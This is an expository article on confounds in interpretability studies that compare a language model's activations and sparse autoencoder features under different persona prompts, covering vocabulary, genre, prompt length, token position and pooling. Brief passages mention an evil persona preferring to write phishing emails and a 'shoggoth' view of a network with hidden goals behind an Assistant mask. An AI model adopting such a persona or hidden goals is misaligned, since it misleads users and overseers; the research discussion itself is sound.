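# Confounds in comparing a language model's internals across persona prompts

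## What is compared when a model is given two personas

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Its training text contains many kinds of speakers, so one network can write as many characters. A user picks the character with a persona prompt, which is text, usually at the start of the input, that specifies which character the model should write as. The prompts "You are a pirate" and "You are an economist" lead to different kinds of answers, although the same network, with the same weights, produces both.

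Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside language models, give one model two persona prompts, ask the same question after each, and compare the numbers the model computes internally. They want to know whether something they find inside, such as a marker for deceit or a plan for a word not yet written, belongs to the character or to the network that predicts the text. But two characters usually differ in more than who they are. They use different words, write in different genres and often come with prompts of different lengths, and all of these differences affect the same numbers.

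### How a persona prompt reaches later words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a small network that works on one token at a time, and both compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The numbers the model computes at each layer for each token are its activations. After the last layer, a final table converts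 the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A persona prompt can influence later words only through attention, because only attention moves information from one token to another. Each attention block contains several heads. For every token, a head computes a key, which marks what kind of information the token holds, and a value, which carries that information. For a later token, the head also computes a query and compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens. It then adds the earlier tokens' values to the later token's residual stream, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

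Tokens attend only backwards, so every token after a persona prompt can attend to it, including those in the question, the formatting marks and the answer. In Llama 3 70B, which has 8 heads in each of 80 layers, the token at position 101 receives about 64,000 links from the previous 100 positions, each 128 numbers wide (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). A persona prompt of 20 tokens would supply 12,800 of those links. The persona can also affect later tokens indirectly, through tokens in between that have attended to it.

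### From activations to features

A single number in the residual stream seldom stands for anything a person could name. Most work in the field assumes that properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a given activation is roughly a sum of a few such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of these directions, called features, from a large sample of activations. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write it as

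$$f = \tau\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here *x* is the activation. The encoder subtracts a constant vector, multiplies by the matrix *W_e* and adds another constant, which yields one score per feature. The threshold step τ then sets most of these scores to zero. In the version *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses, each feature has its own learned threshold, and only scores above it are kept, unchanged. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of *W_d*, and adds up the results to approximate the original activation.

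The dictionaries contain many features, but only a few are active at once. Those in Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, made for a small model of the Gemma 3 family, hold from 16,000 to a million features, and the target number active at once ranges from roughly 10 to 150. A person or another model later labels a feature, for example as "nautical talk", after looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature with a sensible label can still behave erratically. Bolik and colleagues found that some features active on a noun become inactive when an adjective precedes it.

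With activations or features in hand, researchers mostly compute one of these quantities:

- **Difference of means.** Average the activations over many pirate answers, average them over many economist answers, and subtract. The result is a vector with a direction and a length.
- **Cosine similarity.** For two vectors *u* and *v*, divide their dot product by the product of their lengths: *u·v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. It ignores how long they are.
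- **Jaccard overlap.** Take the set of features active in each run, and divide the number in both sets by the number in either. If each run has 40 active features and 30 appear in both, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6.

The Jaccard overlap and the difference of means can disagree. If a feature is active in both runs but ten times stronger under the pirate prompt, the increase affects the difference of means but not the Jaccard overlap, which depends only on whether each feature is active.

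### The character or the predictor

Interest in such comparisons comes from an open question about what an AI assistant is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They then ask what has agency, which roughly means having preferences about the future and acting to bring them about. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulation engine and every goal belongs to a character inside the simulation. On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has goals of its own and the Assistant is a mask. On intermediate views, a routing mechanism might choose among characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has, or a second human-like persona might be playing the Assistant.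 Marks and colleagues think the evidence so far does little to settle the question.

When a feature is compared across two persona prompts, both a change in its activity and the lack of one can be explained in more than one way. If the feature is active under a pirate prompt but not under an economist prompt, it may be specific to the pirate character, or it may only be responding to the pirate's vocabulary. If it is equally active under both, it may belong to the network whichever character is speaking, or it may represent something the two characters happen to share, such as speaking English to a stranger who has asked for advice.

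*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compares the default Assistant of Gemma-3-4B-IT with four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings when researchers strengthen it, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five. It was nearly absent when the user asked for a story about a character. The paper concludes that personas keep a core of Assistant features that characters in stories lack. But the users in the persona data express an emotion in every message, while the users who ask for stories only request that a character have one. A feature that responds to an upset user, regardless of who is answering, would produce the same pattern.

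For plans, the comparison must also separate the planned word from the mechanism that fits the context to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) says that a model engages in latent planning when it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and a context that fits. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model activates features for "accountant" before it has chosen the article, and these push it towards "an". Under a pirate prompt, the most likely noun might be "purser", and the article would then be "a". The planned word would have changed with the persona, but the mechanism that fits the article to the coming noun could be the same.

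Something similar seems to hold for preferences. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much the current persona likes a task. When the task is to write a phishing email, the value along this direction is low for the default Assistant and high for an evil persona. The direction itself stays the same, so whether the representation changes with the persona depends on whether one means the direction or the values along it.

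Plans are also hard to compare, because a word that researchers can decode from the activations may have no effect on what the model writes. *Where's the Plan?* reports that the upcoming rhyme could be decoded at the line break in all three model families tested, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on it there. Decoding a word under both personas therefore shows that the information is present under both, but is not enough to show that the model is planning under either.

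### The pirate and the economist

In an invented example, a researcher gives a model the persona prompt "You are Captain Morrow, a pirate who has sailed the Caribbean for thirty years. Speak as a pirate would, with salt in every line." The user asks, "Should our island put a tax on foreign cloth?" and the model answers, "Arr, tax the cloth and ye'll have smugglers in every cove by winter!" In another run, the prompt is "You are an economist." The model answers the same question, "A tariff would raise the price of cloth for consumers and protect domestic weavers from competition. The net effect on welfare is usually negative."

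The researcher wanted to change the speaker. The two runs in fact differ in all of the following.

| | Pirate run | Economist run |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | a pirate captain | an economist |
| Wording of the persona prompt | a name, a biography and an order about style | a bare job title |
| Length of the persona prompt | 24 words | 4 words |
| Position of the answer's first word | 34th | 14th |
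| Vocabulary of the answer | "arr", "smugglers", "cove" | "tariff", "consumers", "welfare" |
| Genre | spoken banter in dialect | textbook exposition |
| Length of the answer | 13 words, one sentence | 24 words, two sentences |
| Punctuation | dropped letters, an exclamation mark | full stops |
| Argument | people will evade the tax | prices rise and welfare falls |
| Distance from the default Assistant | probably far | probably near |

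The last row is based on *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of 275 roles. In Qwen 3 32B, "pirate" was among the five roles whose activations least resembled those of the default Assistant, while "analyst" and "consultant" were near the Assistant's end of the main axis along which roles vary. An economist would presumably be near that end too. Much of the difference between pirate and economist may therefore be what separates any flamboyant character from the model's ordinary manner.

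Some of the rows concern the prompt and others the answer, and the two affect the activations through different causal paths. The persona prompt affects them directly, because attention carries information from its tokens to every later token. It also affects them indirectly, by changing what the model writes. A pirate prompt, for example, makes "Arr" a likely first word. Once the model writes "Arr", that token is part of the input, with its own starting vector, and every later token can attend to it. By the end of the answer, the activations reflect both the instruction to be a pirate and a dozen words of pirate talk.

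A researcher can separate the paths because the activations depend on the tokens in the input and hardly at all on how they got there. Beckmann and Butlin note that when a model processes a finished transcript it produces essentially the same activations as when it wrote the text, apart from small rounding errors. So one can place the pirate's answer behind the economist's prompt and record what happens. Let *a*(*P*, *p*) be the average activation over the pirate's answer *p* when the pirate's prompt *P* comes before it, and let *E* and *e* be the economist's prompt and answer. Then

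$$\underbrace{a(P,p)-a(E,e)}_{\text{total difference}} = \underbrace{a(P,p)-a(E,p)}_{\text{speaker effect}} + \underbrace{a(E,p)-a(E,e)}_{\text{text effect}}$$

The speaker effect is the difference in the model's internals when the persona prompt changes and the text stays the same, and the text effect is the difference when the text changes and the prompt stays the same. Suppose a feature for nautical talk averages 9 on the pirate's answer after the pirate's prompt, 7 on the same answer after the economist's prompt, and 1 on the economist's answer after the economist's prompt. The total difference is 8, of which 2 is speaker effect and 6 is text effect. Someone who saw only the 9 and the 1 would call this a pirate feature, even though most of the difference comes from the text.

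The split between speaker effect and text effect depends on which answer one holds fixed. If the feature averages 1.5 on the economist's answer behind the pirate's prompt, the speaker effect on that text is only 0.5, and the text effect under the pirate's prompt is 7.5. Measuring all four combinations of prompt and answer reveals this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) did so for a model's uncertainty about its next token under eight personas.

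The speaker effect also includes any effects of the prompts' length and wording; here, one prompt has 24 words and the other has 4. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) keeps these effects small by using prompts in which a single token distinguishes one identity from another. The text effect can also include information about the speaker, because a network that processes "ye'll have smugglers in every cove" may well represent a pirate whatever the prompt said.

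Published studies differ in which of these quantities they measure. Lu and colleagues measured the total difference. For each role, they combined five persona prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They discarded the answers that were out of character and averaged the activations over the rest, so their pirate vector is an average over pirate talk. They also ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has no assistant training, on answers written by the assistant version. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two versions, which they take as a sign that the directions exist before assistant training. But both versions processed the same answers, which could account for some of the match.

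In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) isolated the effect of the speaker by keeping the text the same. A model wrote one answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then fed the model that exact answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious.

Where in the text the features are recorded also matters. Danilov and colleagues recorded them at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at each "I" inside the reply. The reply does not exist yet at the formatting tokens, so the text effect there is zero for the two thirds of their messages that were identical for the Assistant and every persona. There is a text effect at each "I", because every persona wrote its own reply. Even readings at the last formatting token can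 mislead, since the activations there already make some first words more likely than others. A feature that only promotes "Arr" would show up at that token as a speaker effect, before the model has written any pirate talk.

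## Genre and vocabulary as causes of feature differences

The text effect can only be large if different personas write different texts. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, measured this difference in encyclopedia articles. They had language models write about the same subjects under persona prompts for a neutral scientific writer, a left-leaning writer and a conservative writer. For each model and topic, they compared pairs of articles on 30 subjects using simple word counts.

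The articles share little phrasing. For two articles on the same subject, the Jaccard overlap between their sets of trigrams (runs of three consecutive words) was 0.04 to 0.17, depending on the model, the topic and the pair of personas. If both articles have equally many trigrams, 8% to 29% of those in one also occur in the other. The use of function words, which are grammatical words such as "the" and "of", differed little between personas. The cosine similarity between two personas' counts of 100 such words was 0.96 to 0.98.

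Content words also differed between the personas. Articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia had 5.6 more words per thousand from a list that includes "plunder" and "exploitation" under the left-leaning prompt than under the conservative one. In articles on the US civil rights movement, "Malcolm" was more frequent under the left-leaning prompt and "Lincoln" under the conservative one. In articles on quantum physics, only one vocabulary difference was statistically significant. The size of the text effect in a persona study therefore depends partly on the topic.

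Almost any two encyclopedia articles in English would probably have similar function-word counts, because a few very common words dominate them. The stable function words may therefore not be a sign, as Saeed and Razniewski take them to be, that the model's own identity persists under every persona. They also don't report how much phrasing two articles written under the same persona share, so some of the divergence between personas may be no more than would appear in any second draft. However, their personas all write in one genre, and personas with different genres and vocabularies, such as a pirate and an economist, would presumably share even fewer phrases.

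Features that detect content words and phrases will differ between personas even if nothing else does, so a difference in vocabulary can be mistaken for a deeper one. Features that detect function words and ordinary grammar will be active under both personas. This raises the overlap between the two sets of features and makes averages over all tokens look alike, which can hide real differences.

### How a word detector becomes a persona feature

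Suppose a feature has the value 10 on the token "ye" and 0 on every other token. It would have the same value on "ye" in a hymn or a user's question, so it carries no information about who is speaking. A researcher has a model answer 100 questions as a pirate and the same 100 as an economist, and records each feature's highest value in each answer. "Ye" occurs in 90 of the pirate's answers and none of the economist's, so this feature's highest value averages 9 for the pirate and 0 for the economist.

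To find the features that differ most, the researcher ranks them by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread within each group:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_P - \bar a_E}{s}$$

The averages are over the pirate's and the economist's answers, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is a large effect. For the "ye" feature, *s* is about 2.1 and *d* is about 4.2.

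Suppose another feature does represent the speaker but separates the two personas less cleanly. It averages 6 for the pirate and 4 for the economist, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, so its *d* is 1, and the word detector ranks far above it. When the researcher looks up the texts that most activate the word detector, all of them are pirate talk, so "pirate persona" seems like a natural label.

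The word detector would still average 9 if the pirate's answers were placed after the economist's prompt, so the whole difference comes from the text of the answers. A feature for a register, such as informal speech, can mislead in the same way but is harder to spot, because it may respond to a combination of dropped letters, short clauses and exclamation marks rather than to any single word.

### The test on "reasoning features"

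The closest thoroughly tested parallel to persona studies comes from research on how models reason, which has used the same procedure. Researchers compare text in which a model works through a problem step by step with other text, and interpret the features that differ most as reasoning features. But step-by-step text is also full of words such as "wait" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words.

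The study took its reasoning texts from two collections: s1K, which has worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which has step-by-step answers to general questions. Its other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The study sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into 64-token pieces and recorded each feature's highest value in each piece. It then ranked the features by Cohen's *d* and kept the top 100 as candidates. The candidates' average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

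For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which the feature was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these tokens into the ordinary texts, for example by putting three at the start or scattering them through the passage. In other versions they inserted two-word or three-word sequences, or tokens together with the words that often precede them. A feature that responds to reasoning should not activate on a stray "wait" in a web page. Ma and colleagues classed each feature by the largest increase that any version produced: large (*d* of at least 0.8), medium (0.5 to 0.8), small (0.2 to 0.5) or negligible.

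The results varied a good deal between models. These are six of the 22 configurations, with the number of candidates out of 100 in each class:

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | s1K | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | s1K | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
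| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | s1K | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In the 14 main configurations, the inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates at least slightly. Including the other eight, which used additional models or other ways of ranking the features, the range is 43% to 96%. Choosing the strongest of several versions raises these shares somewhat. Large effects occurred in 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, but in at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models. Many of the supposed reasoning features therefore respond strongly to a few words, though the share depends heavily on the model.

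A feature that does not respond to single tokens may still respond to a style. For candidates with negligible effects, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about what the feature detects and to write counterexamples. Some were passages that matched the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, which counted if they raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. Others were paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature.

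Of the 248 features tested this way in the main experiments, none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of a problem, as in "We are given". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is strict. A feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly could also fail, because the ten-round search only has to find exceptions. The result is evidence against the claim that a single feature represents only reasoning. Reasoning could still be spread over many features or share a feature with a verbal cue, and Ma and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

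### Why a sparse dictionary keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect word detectors in a feature dictionary. They suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here *v₁* is the direction of a cue that recurs in every such text, such as the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, including phrasing and division into steps. It is random, spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions and has an expected squared length of 1, so *b* sets the size of the varying part.

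The dictionary in this model is ideal: it contains exactly these *k* directions, all at right angles. The scores *z* are those that minimise

$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the columns of *W* are the directions. The first term is the error in reconstructing *h*, and the second adds a cost of λ for every unit of activity, which keeps the code sparse.

Because the directions are at right angles, one can find the best score for each separately. It is the true amount along that direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the amount was smaller than λ/2 to begin with. The cue lies along a single direction, so its score is *a* − λ/2 as long as *a* is larger than that cut. The varied part is divided among *k* − 1 directions, and a typical one has only *b*/√(*k* − 1). When that is well below λ/2, nearly all of these scores are zero. The theorem puts a limit on the expected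 squared size of what survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{2:k}\|_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For instance, suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the varied part has 100 directions. The cue's score is 0.75, so it keeps three quarters of its strength. A typical varied direction has size 0.1, which is below the cut of 0.25, and at most 1.4% of the varied part's original squared size survives. The code therefore contains almost only the cue, even though the cue and the varied part were equally large in the activation.

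Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep only the *K* largest scores. With *K* = 10 and 1,000 varied directions, such a dictionary recovers at most 17% of the varied part on average. Neither result exactly describes the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use learned thresholds.

The theorem compares a stable component with a varied one. It is an assumption that the stable component is a word and that the varied one contains the reasoning. If reasoning added one fixed direction to every activation, the dictionary would keep that direction as easily as it keeps the one for "wait". Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and the claim depends on those experiments.

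### What carries over to personas

Persona comparisons can select features in almost the same way. A study that lets each persona write its own answers and ranks features by how much they differ is open to the same mistake. The injection test is easy to adapt. Researchers could insert "ye" and "cove" into the economist's answers and check whether the "pirate feature" becomes active.

A positive result would be harder to interpret than it is for reasoning. A few words of dialect are good evidence about who is speaking, so a feature that represents the speaker might also respond to them. It would help to compare an economist who lapses into dialect with one who quotes a sailor using the same words, because the words are evidence about the economist only in the first case.

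The size of the effect may not carry over to persona studies. Ma and colleagues compared worked solutions with general web text, which differ in topic and format as well as in reasoning. Persona studies often put the same questions to every persona, which removes some of the differences in topic and format. The persona prompt also contains information about the speaker, and the reasoning study had no equivalent.

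The theorem is also less of a problem if a persona has its own stable direction, and there is some reason to think it might. Lu and colleagues needed only 4, 8 and 19 directions in their three models to account for 70% of the variation among several hundred role vectors. If personas vary in so few ways, a sparse dictionary could perhaps keep a direction for each. But the vectors are computed from answers the models gave in each role, so some of the directions may reflect style. Lu and colleagues also average activations without a sparse dictionary, so the theorem does not apply to their method, although the text effect does.

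### What text the persona studies read

Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* compares eight personas in Gemma-2-2B using features and attribution graphs, which map the features that contribute to a particular output. The Jaccard overlap between pairs of personas averaged 21.3% and ranged from 15.9% to 27.1%. If two personas have the same number of features, an overlap of 21.3% means that each shares about 35% of its features with the other. Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features.

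Murugan concludes that personas have specialised circuits. Whether the feature overlap supports this depends on which words the graphs explain. If one graph explains "Arr" and another explains "tariff", many of their features should differ because the outputs do. The signature features are concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26 layers. Murugan takes this to mean that personas are high-level programs built on top of ordinary language processing. But late layers are also where a model prepares its next token, as Ma and colleagues note when they choose which layers to study, so features for particular words should appear there too. The overlap is also hard to judge without a noise floor, meaning the overlap between two versions of one persona. Murugan found that steering the model with the signature features changed its output, which is evidence that they have an effect, but steering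 with a feature that promotes "Arr" would also change the output.

Lu and colleagues computed each role vector by averaging over that role's own answers. Every role answered the same questions, so the questions cannot have caused differences in topic. Using several prompts per role made the wording of any one prompt matter less, and steering along the main axis changed how readily the models took on other characters. However, none of these controls holds the words of the answers fixed. Filtering out answers that were out of character may even have increased the text's effect on the vectors, because the remaining answers are presumably those with the most distinctive style.

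The axes came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It uses no labels, so researchers have to name the axes afterwards by looking at which roles lie at each end. One axis in Gemma 2 27B has the chef, the bartender and the playwright at one end and the synthesizer, the theorist and the perfectionist at the other. Lu and colleagues call it "informal" to "systematic", which describes register as much as character. On the model's main axis, the bard and the bohemian are opposite the engineer and the analyst, so this axis could also reflect the difference between poetry and reports.

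Some of Lu and colleagues' other results fit that reading. In conversations without a persona prompt, technical questions and requests for bounded tasks kept the model near the Assistant's end of the axis, while requests to write in a particular authorial voice moved it away. A model that writes an ironic paragraph on request may still be the Assistant, even though the genre of its text has changed. The angel and the demon were also about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis evidently misses an important difference between them, and they may be equally far away partly because both speak in a lofty way.

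When the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the assistant version's answers, the two versions' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 for every role. This would be expected if the text determines most of each vector, but it would also happen if both versions infer the same speaker from the text.

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave models short statements, such as "I believe strongly in family values and traditions", without telling them to adopt a persona. They recorded the activations at the last token of each statement. The statements covered 14 personas in politics, ethics and personality, with 300 that fitted each persona and 300 that did not. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, they searched for the subset of the 4,096 activation values that best identified a given group of statements.

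The method identified topics more reliably than personas. Its precision, the share of the statements it picked out that belonged to the target group, was at least 88% for whole topics. When it had to distinguish one persona from the others in its topic, precision was only 42% to 63% for nine of the 14 personas. Among the political personas, it was 97% for opponents of LGBTQ rights and 74% for opponents of immigration, but 57% for liberals and 47% for conservatives. Opponents of immigration talk about immigration, while liberals and conservatives talk about many of the same subjects. The method may therefore have been detecting subject matter even where it appeared to detect a persona.

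Cintas and colleagues compared the statements that fit each persona with those in the same set that do not, which partly controls for subject matter. Precision was at least 77% for all 14 personas. From these comparisons, they mainly concluded that the model represents political views more distinctly than ethical ones. The five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the 4,096 positions, while the four political ones shared only 9.4%. The ethical personas may overlap more because their statements have more vocabulary in common, such as "moral" and "right".

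Even these sets may differ in surface features. For the personality personas, statements that fit the persona and statements that didn't already formed fairly distinct clusters in a layer next to the input. Their silhouette scores, which measure cluster separation from −1 to 1, were 0.50 to 0.64 in that layer and about 0.8 in the last layer. The last token's vector can hold little of a sentence's meaning so close to the input, so differences in the last word or punctuation could account for part of the separation.

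Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, avoided the problem of different answers by reading only the input. They took 350 mathematics questions and presented them with and without a persona instruction, such as one to answer in Chinese or to use emoji. A classifier learned a direction *w* that separates the two kinds of prompt. They removed that direction from the activations with the projection

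$$P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2}$$

and trained a new classifier on what was left, repeating this until the classifier could do no better than chance. The removed directions together make up the persona subspace.

Both personas get the same questions, which controls well for topic. But the activations are averaged over all input tokens, including the persona instruction. If the instruction has 12 tokens and the question 48, a fifth of the average comes from the instruction. A classifier could tell the prompts apart at the first layer, before the network has computed anything, because only one of them contains the word "emoji". The subspace may therefore represent the words that describe the persona as well as, or instead of, the state they produce.

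Malik and ElSherief also scaled the subspace up and down while the model ran, which raised and lowered emoji use in Llama 3 8B, so the subspace affects the output. However, they also scaled it at the instruction's tokens, and removing the trace of "use emoji" from those tokens would keep the instruction from affecting the rest of the text. Averaging only over the question's tokens, which are identical in both prompts, would separate the persona's description from its effect on how the model processes the question.

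### Whether style belongs to the persona

One can object that the text effect is a large part of what a persona is, so a researcher who subtracts it discards the thing they set out to study. People recognise fictional characters largely by how they speak, and a pirate who talks like an economist would hardly count as a pirate. Ma and colleagues make a similar concession about reasoning, that verbal patterns can be a genuine part of how a model expresses it. Saeed and Razniewski's results also fit the objection. Their personas changed the vocabulary and emphasis of the articles, while factual precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas for the same model and topic.

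The total difference is a fair quantity to measure, as the objection says. Someone checking whether a deployed model has drifted from its usual manner can use a direction that mixes speaker and style, and may not care how much each contributes. Lu and colleagues use their axis this way, and their drift results do not require separating the two.

The total feature difference between personas is not evidence that the model represents the speaker separately from the words. Showing that requires cases in which the speaker doesn't match the vocabulary, such as a pirate dictating a formal letter to the governor or an economist reading a sea shanty aloud. A representation of the speaker should still indicate the pirate in the letter and the economist in the shanty, whereas a detector of nautical vocabulary would be active only in the shanty.

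## Prompt length and token position as causes of feature differences

Even if the pirate and the economist used the same vocabulary, their features could differ because their texts have different lengths. The pirate's longer prompt moves the question and the answer to later positions and gives attention more text to draw on. The economist's longer answer gives every feature more chances to become active. When a study compares a persona with no persona, it may also be that only one input contains a system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's first message.

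### What changes with position

The first token of an input can distort an average over tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's residual stream vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Suppose this vector has length 10 and points in a direction that no other token's vector shares. It contributes 10/14, or 0.71, to the average over a 14-token input, but only 10/34, or 0.29, to the average over a 34-token input. The averages then differ by 0.42 in that direction, although the first token is the same in both. Malik and ElSherief's method averages over all input tokens, so it could have this problem unless it leaves out the first token. The formatting tokens that open a user's message can also have very long vectors, and *Gemma Scope* left them out when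 training its dictionaries for a chat model.

Feature dictionaries also describe some positions better than others. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suspected that later positions hold more features. *Priors in Time* (2025) supports this idea. It found that the estimated intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, rises steadily with position. *Gemma Scope* reports that in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error starts near zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. It is almost flat after 100 tokens for dictionaries trained on attention outputs, but levels off more gradually for the residual stream. Differences in length therefore probably matter most when persona prompts are short, because the error changes fastest near the start. For example, adding 20 tokens before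 a question probably matters more if the question would otherwise begin at position 5 than at position 500.

Some features track position itself. Of the two features that Gao and colleagues found active most often in GPT-2 small, one becomes stronger towards the end of the text and the other towards its beginning, unsurprisingly, since GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found position features in Gemma 2 too, even though its attention uses only the distances between tokens. They correlated the strength of features active on more than 10% of tokens with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. Features that track the place in a sentence or paragraph occur mostly before layer 10, while those that track the distance from the start occur throughout the model.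 A feature that tracks the distance from the start would differ between the pirate's first word, at position 34, and the economist's, at position 14, regardless of the persona.

### How answer length biases pooled features

To compare whole answers, researchers pool each feature's values over the tokens of an answer into a single number. If a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it is active at least once in *n* tokens is

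$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a feature fires independently on each token with probability *p* = 0.01, it has an 18% chance of firing at least once in a 20-token answer and a 63% chance in a 100-token answer. Out of 1,000 such features, about 182 would appear in the short answer and 634 in the long one. Even if the long answer's set contained every feature in the short one's, the Jaccard overlap would be 182/634, or 0.29.

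If the features occur independently in the two answers, the expected overlap is about 0.16. It is 0.10 for two 20-token answers and 0.46 for two 100-token answers. The speaker is the same in all three cases, so a low overlap between two personas is hard to interpret without knowing how long their answers were.

A real feature's activations are not independent from token to token. Sun and colleagues found some features that stay active over long stretches of text, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds a dictionary whose features can carry context over different ranges. If a feature is still active on 1% of tokens, but only in runs of five, it appears in roughly 5% of 20-token answers and 19% of 100-token answers. Both figures are lower than they would be with independent activations, but the long answer is still about four times as likely to contain the feature.

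The size of the bias depends on the pooling rule. This table is for a hypothetical feature that has an independent 1% chance of being active on each token, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10 when active.

| Pooling rule | 20-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Union: share of answers in which the feature is ever active | 18% | 63% |
| Maximum: highest value in the answer, on average | 0.9 | 3.7 |
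| Sum of all values, on average | 1 | 5 |
| Mean over all tokens, on average | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The union is common in practice, sometimes under another name. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) summed each feature's values over a text and recorded only whether the total was above zero. The resulting feature sets classified texts better than raw activations or word counts did. But a classifier can exploit differences in text length, so good accuracy does not show that the sets are free of length bias.

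Averaging over tokens removes length bias for a feature that is active at a constant rate, although averages over short answers are noisier, but it creates length bias for a feature that is active once per answer. If a feature has the value 10 on an opening "Arr" and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.5 in a 20-token answer and 0.1 in a 100-token one, while its maximum is 10 in both. In general, a feature's mean is at most its maximum multiplied by the share of tokens on which it is active. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses this rule to prove a theorem.

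*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found the same dilution in pairs of prompts that share all their tokens except the last. The difference between the two averages was the difference at the last token divided by the number of tokens. Prompts typically had 17 to 20 tokens in a set of short factual claims and about 195 in a set of film reviews, so the same last-token difference would look about ten times smaller in the reviews. Taking the maximum works better for features that mark a single event and averaging works better for features that recur, so no single rule suits a study that ranks thousands of features of both kinds.

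### Truncation and fixed positions

The simplest remedy is to give every text the same number of tokens, as Ma and colleagues did with their 64-token pieces. For answers, one can keep only the first 20 tokens of each. However, the opening of a long answer is not equivalent to a complete short one. The economist may have given only a definition when the pirate has already given a verdict and stopped. Drawing 20-token windows at random from the whole answer avoids favouring openings, but the windows then come from different token positions.

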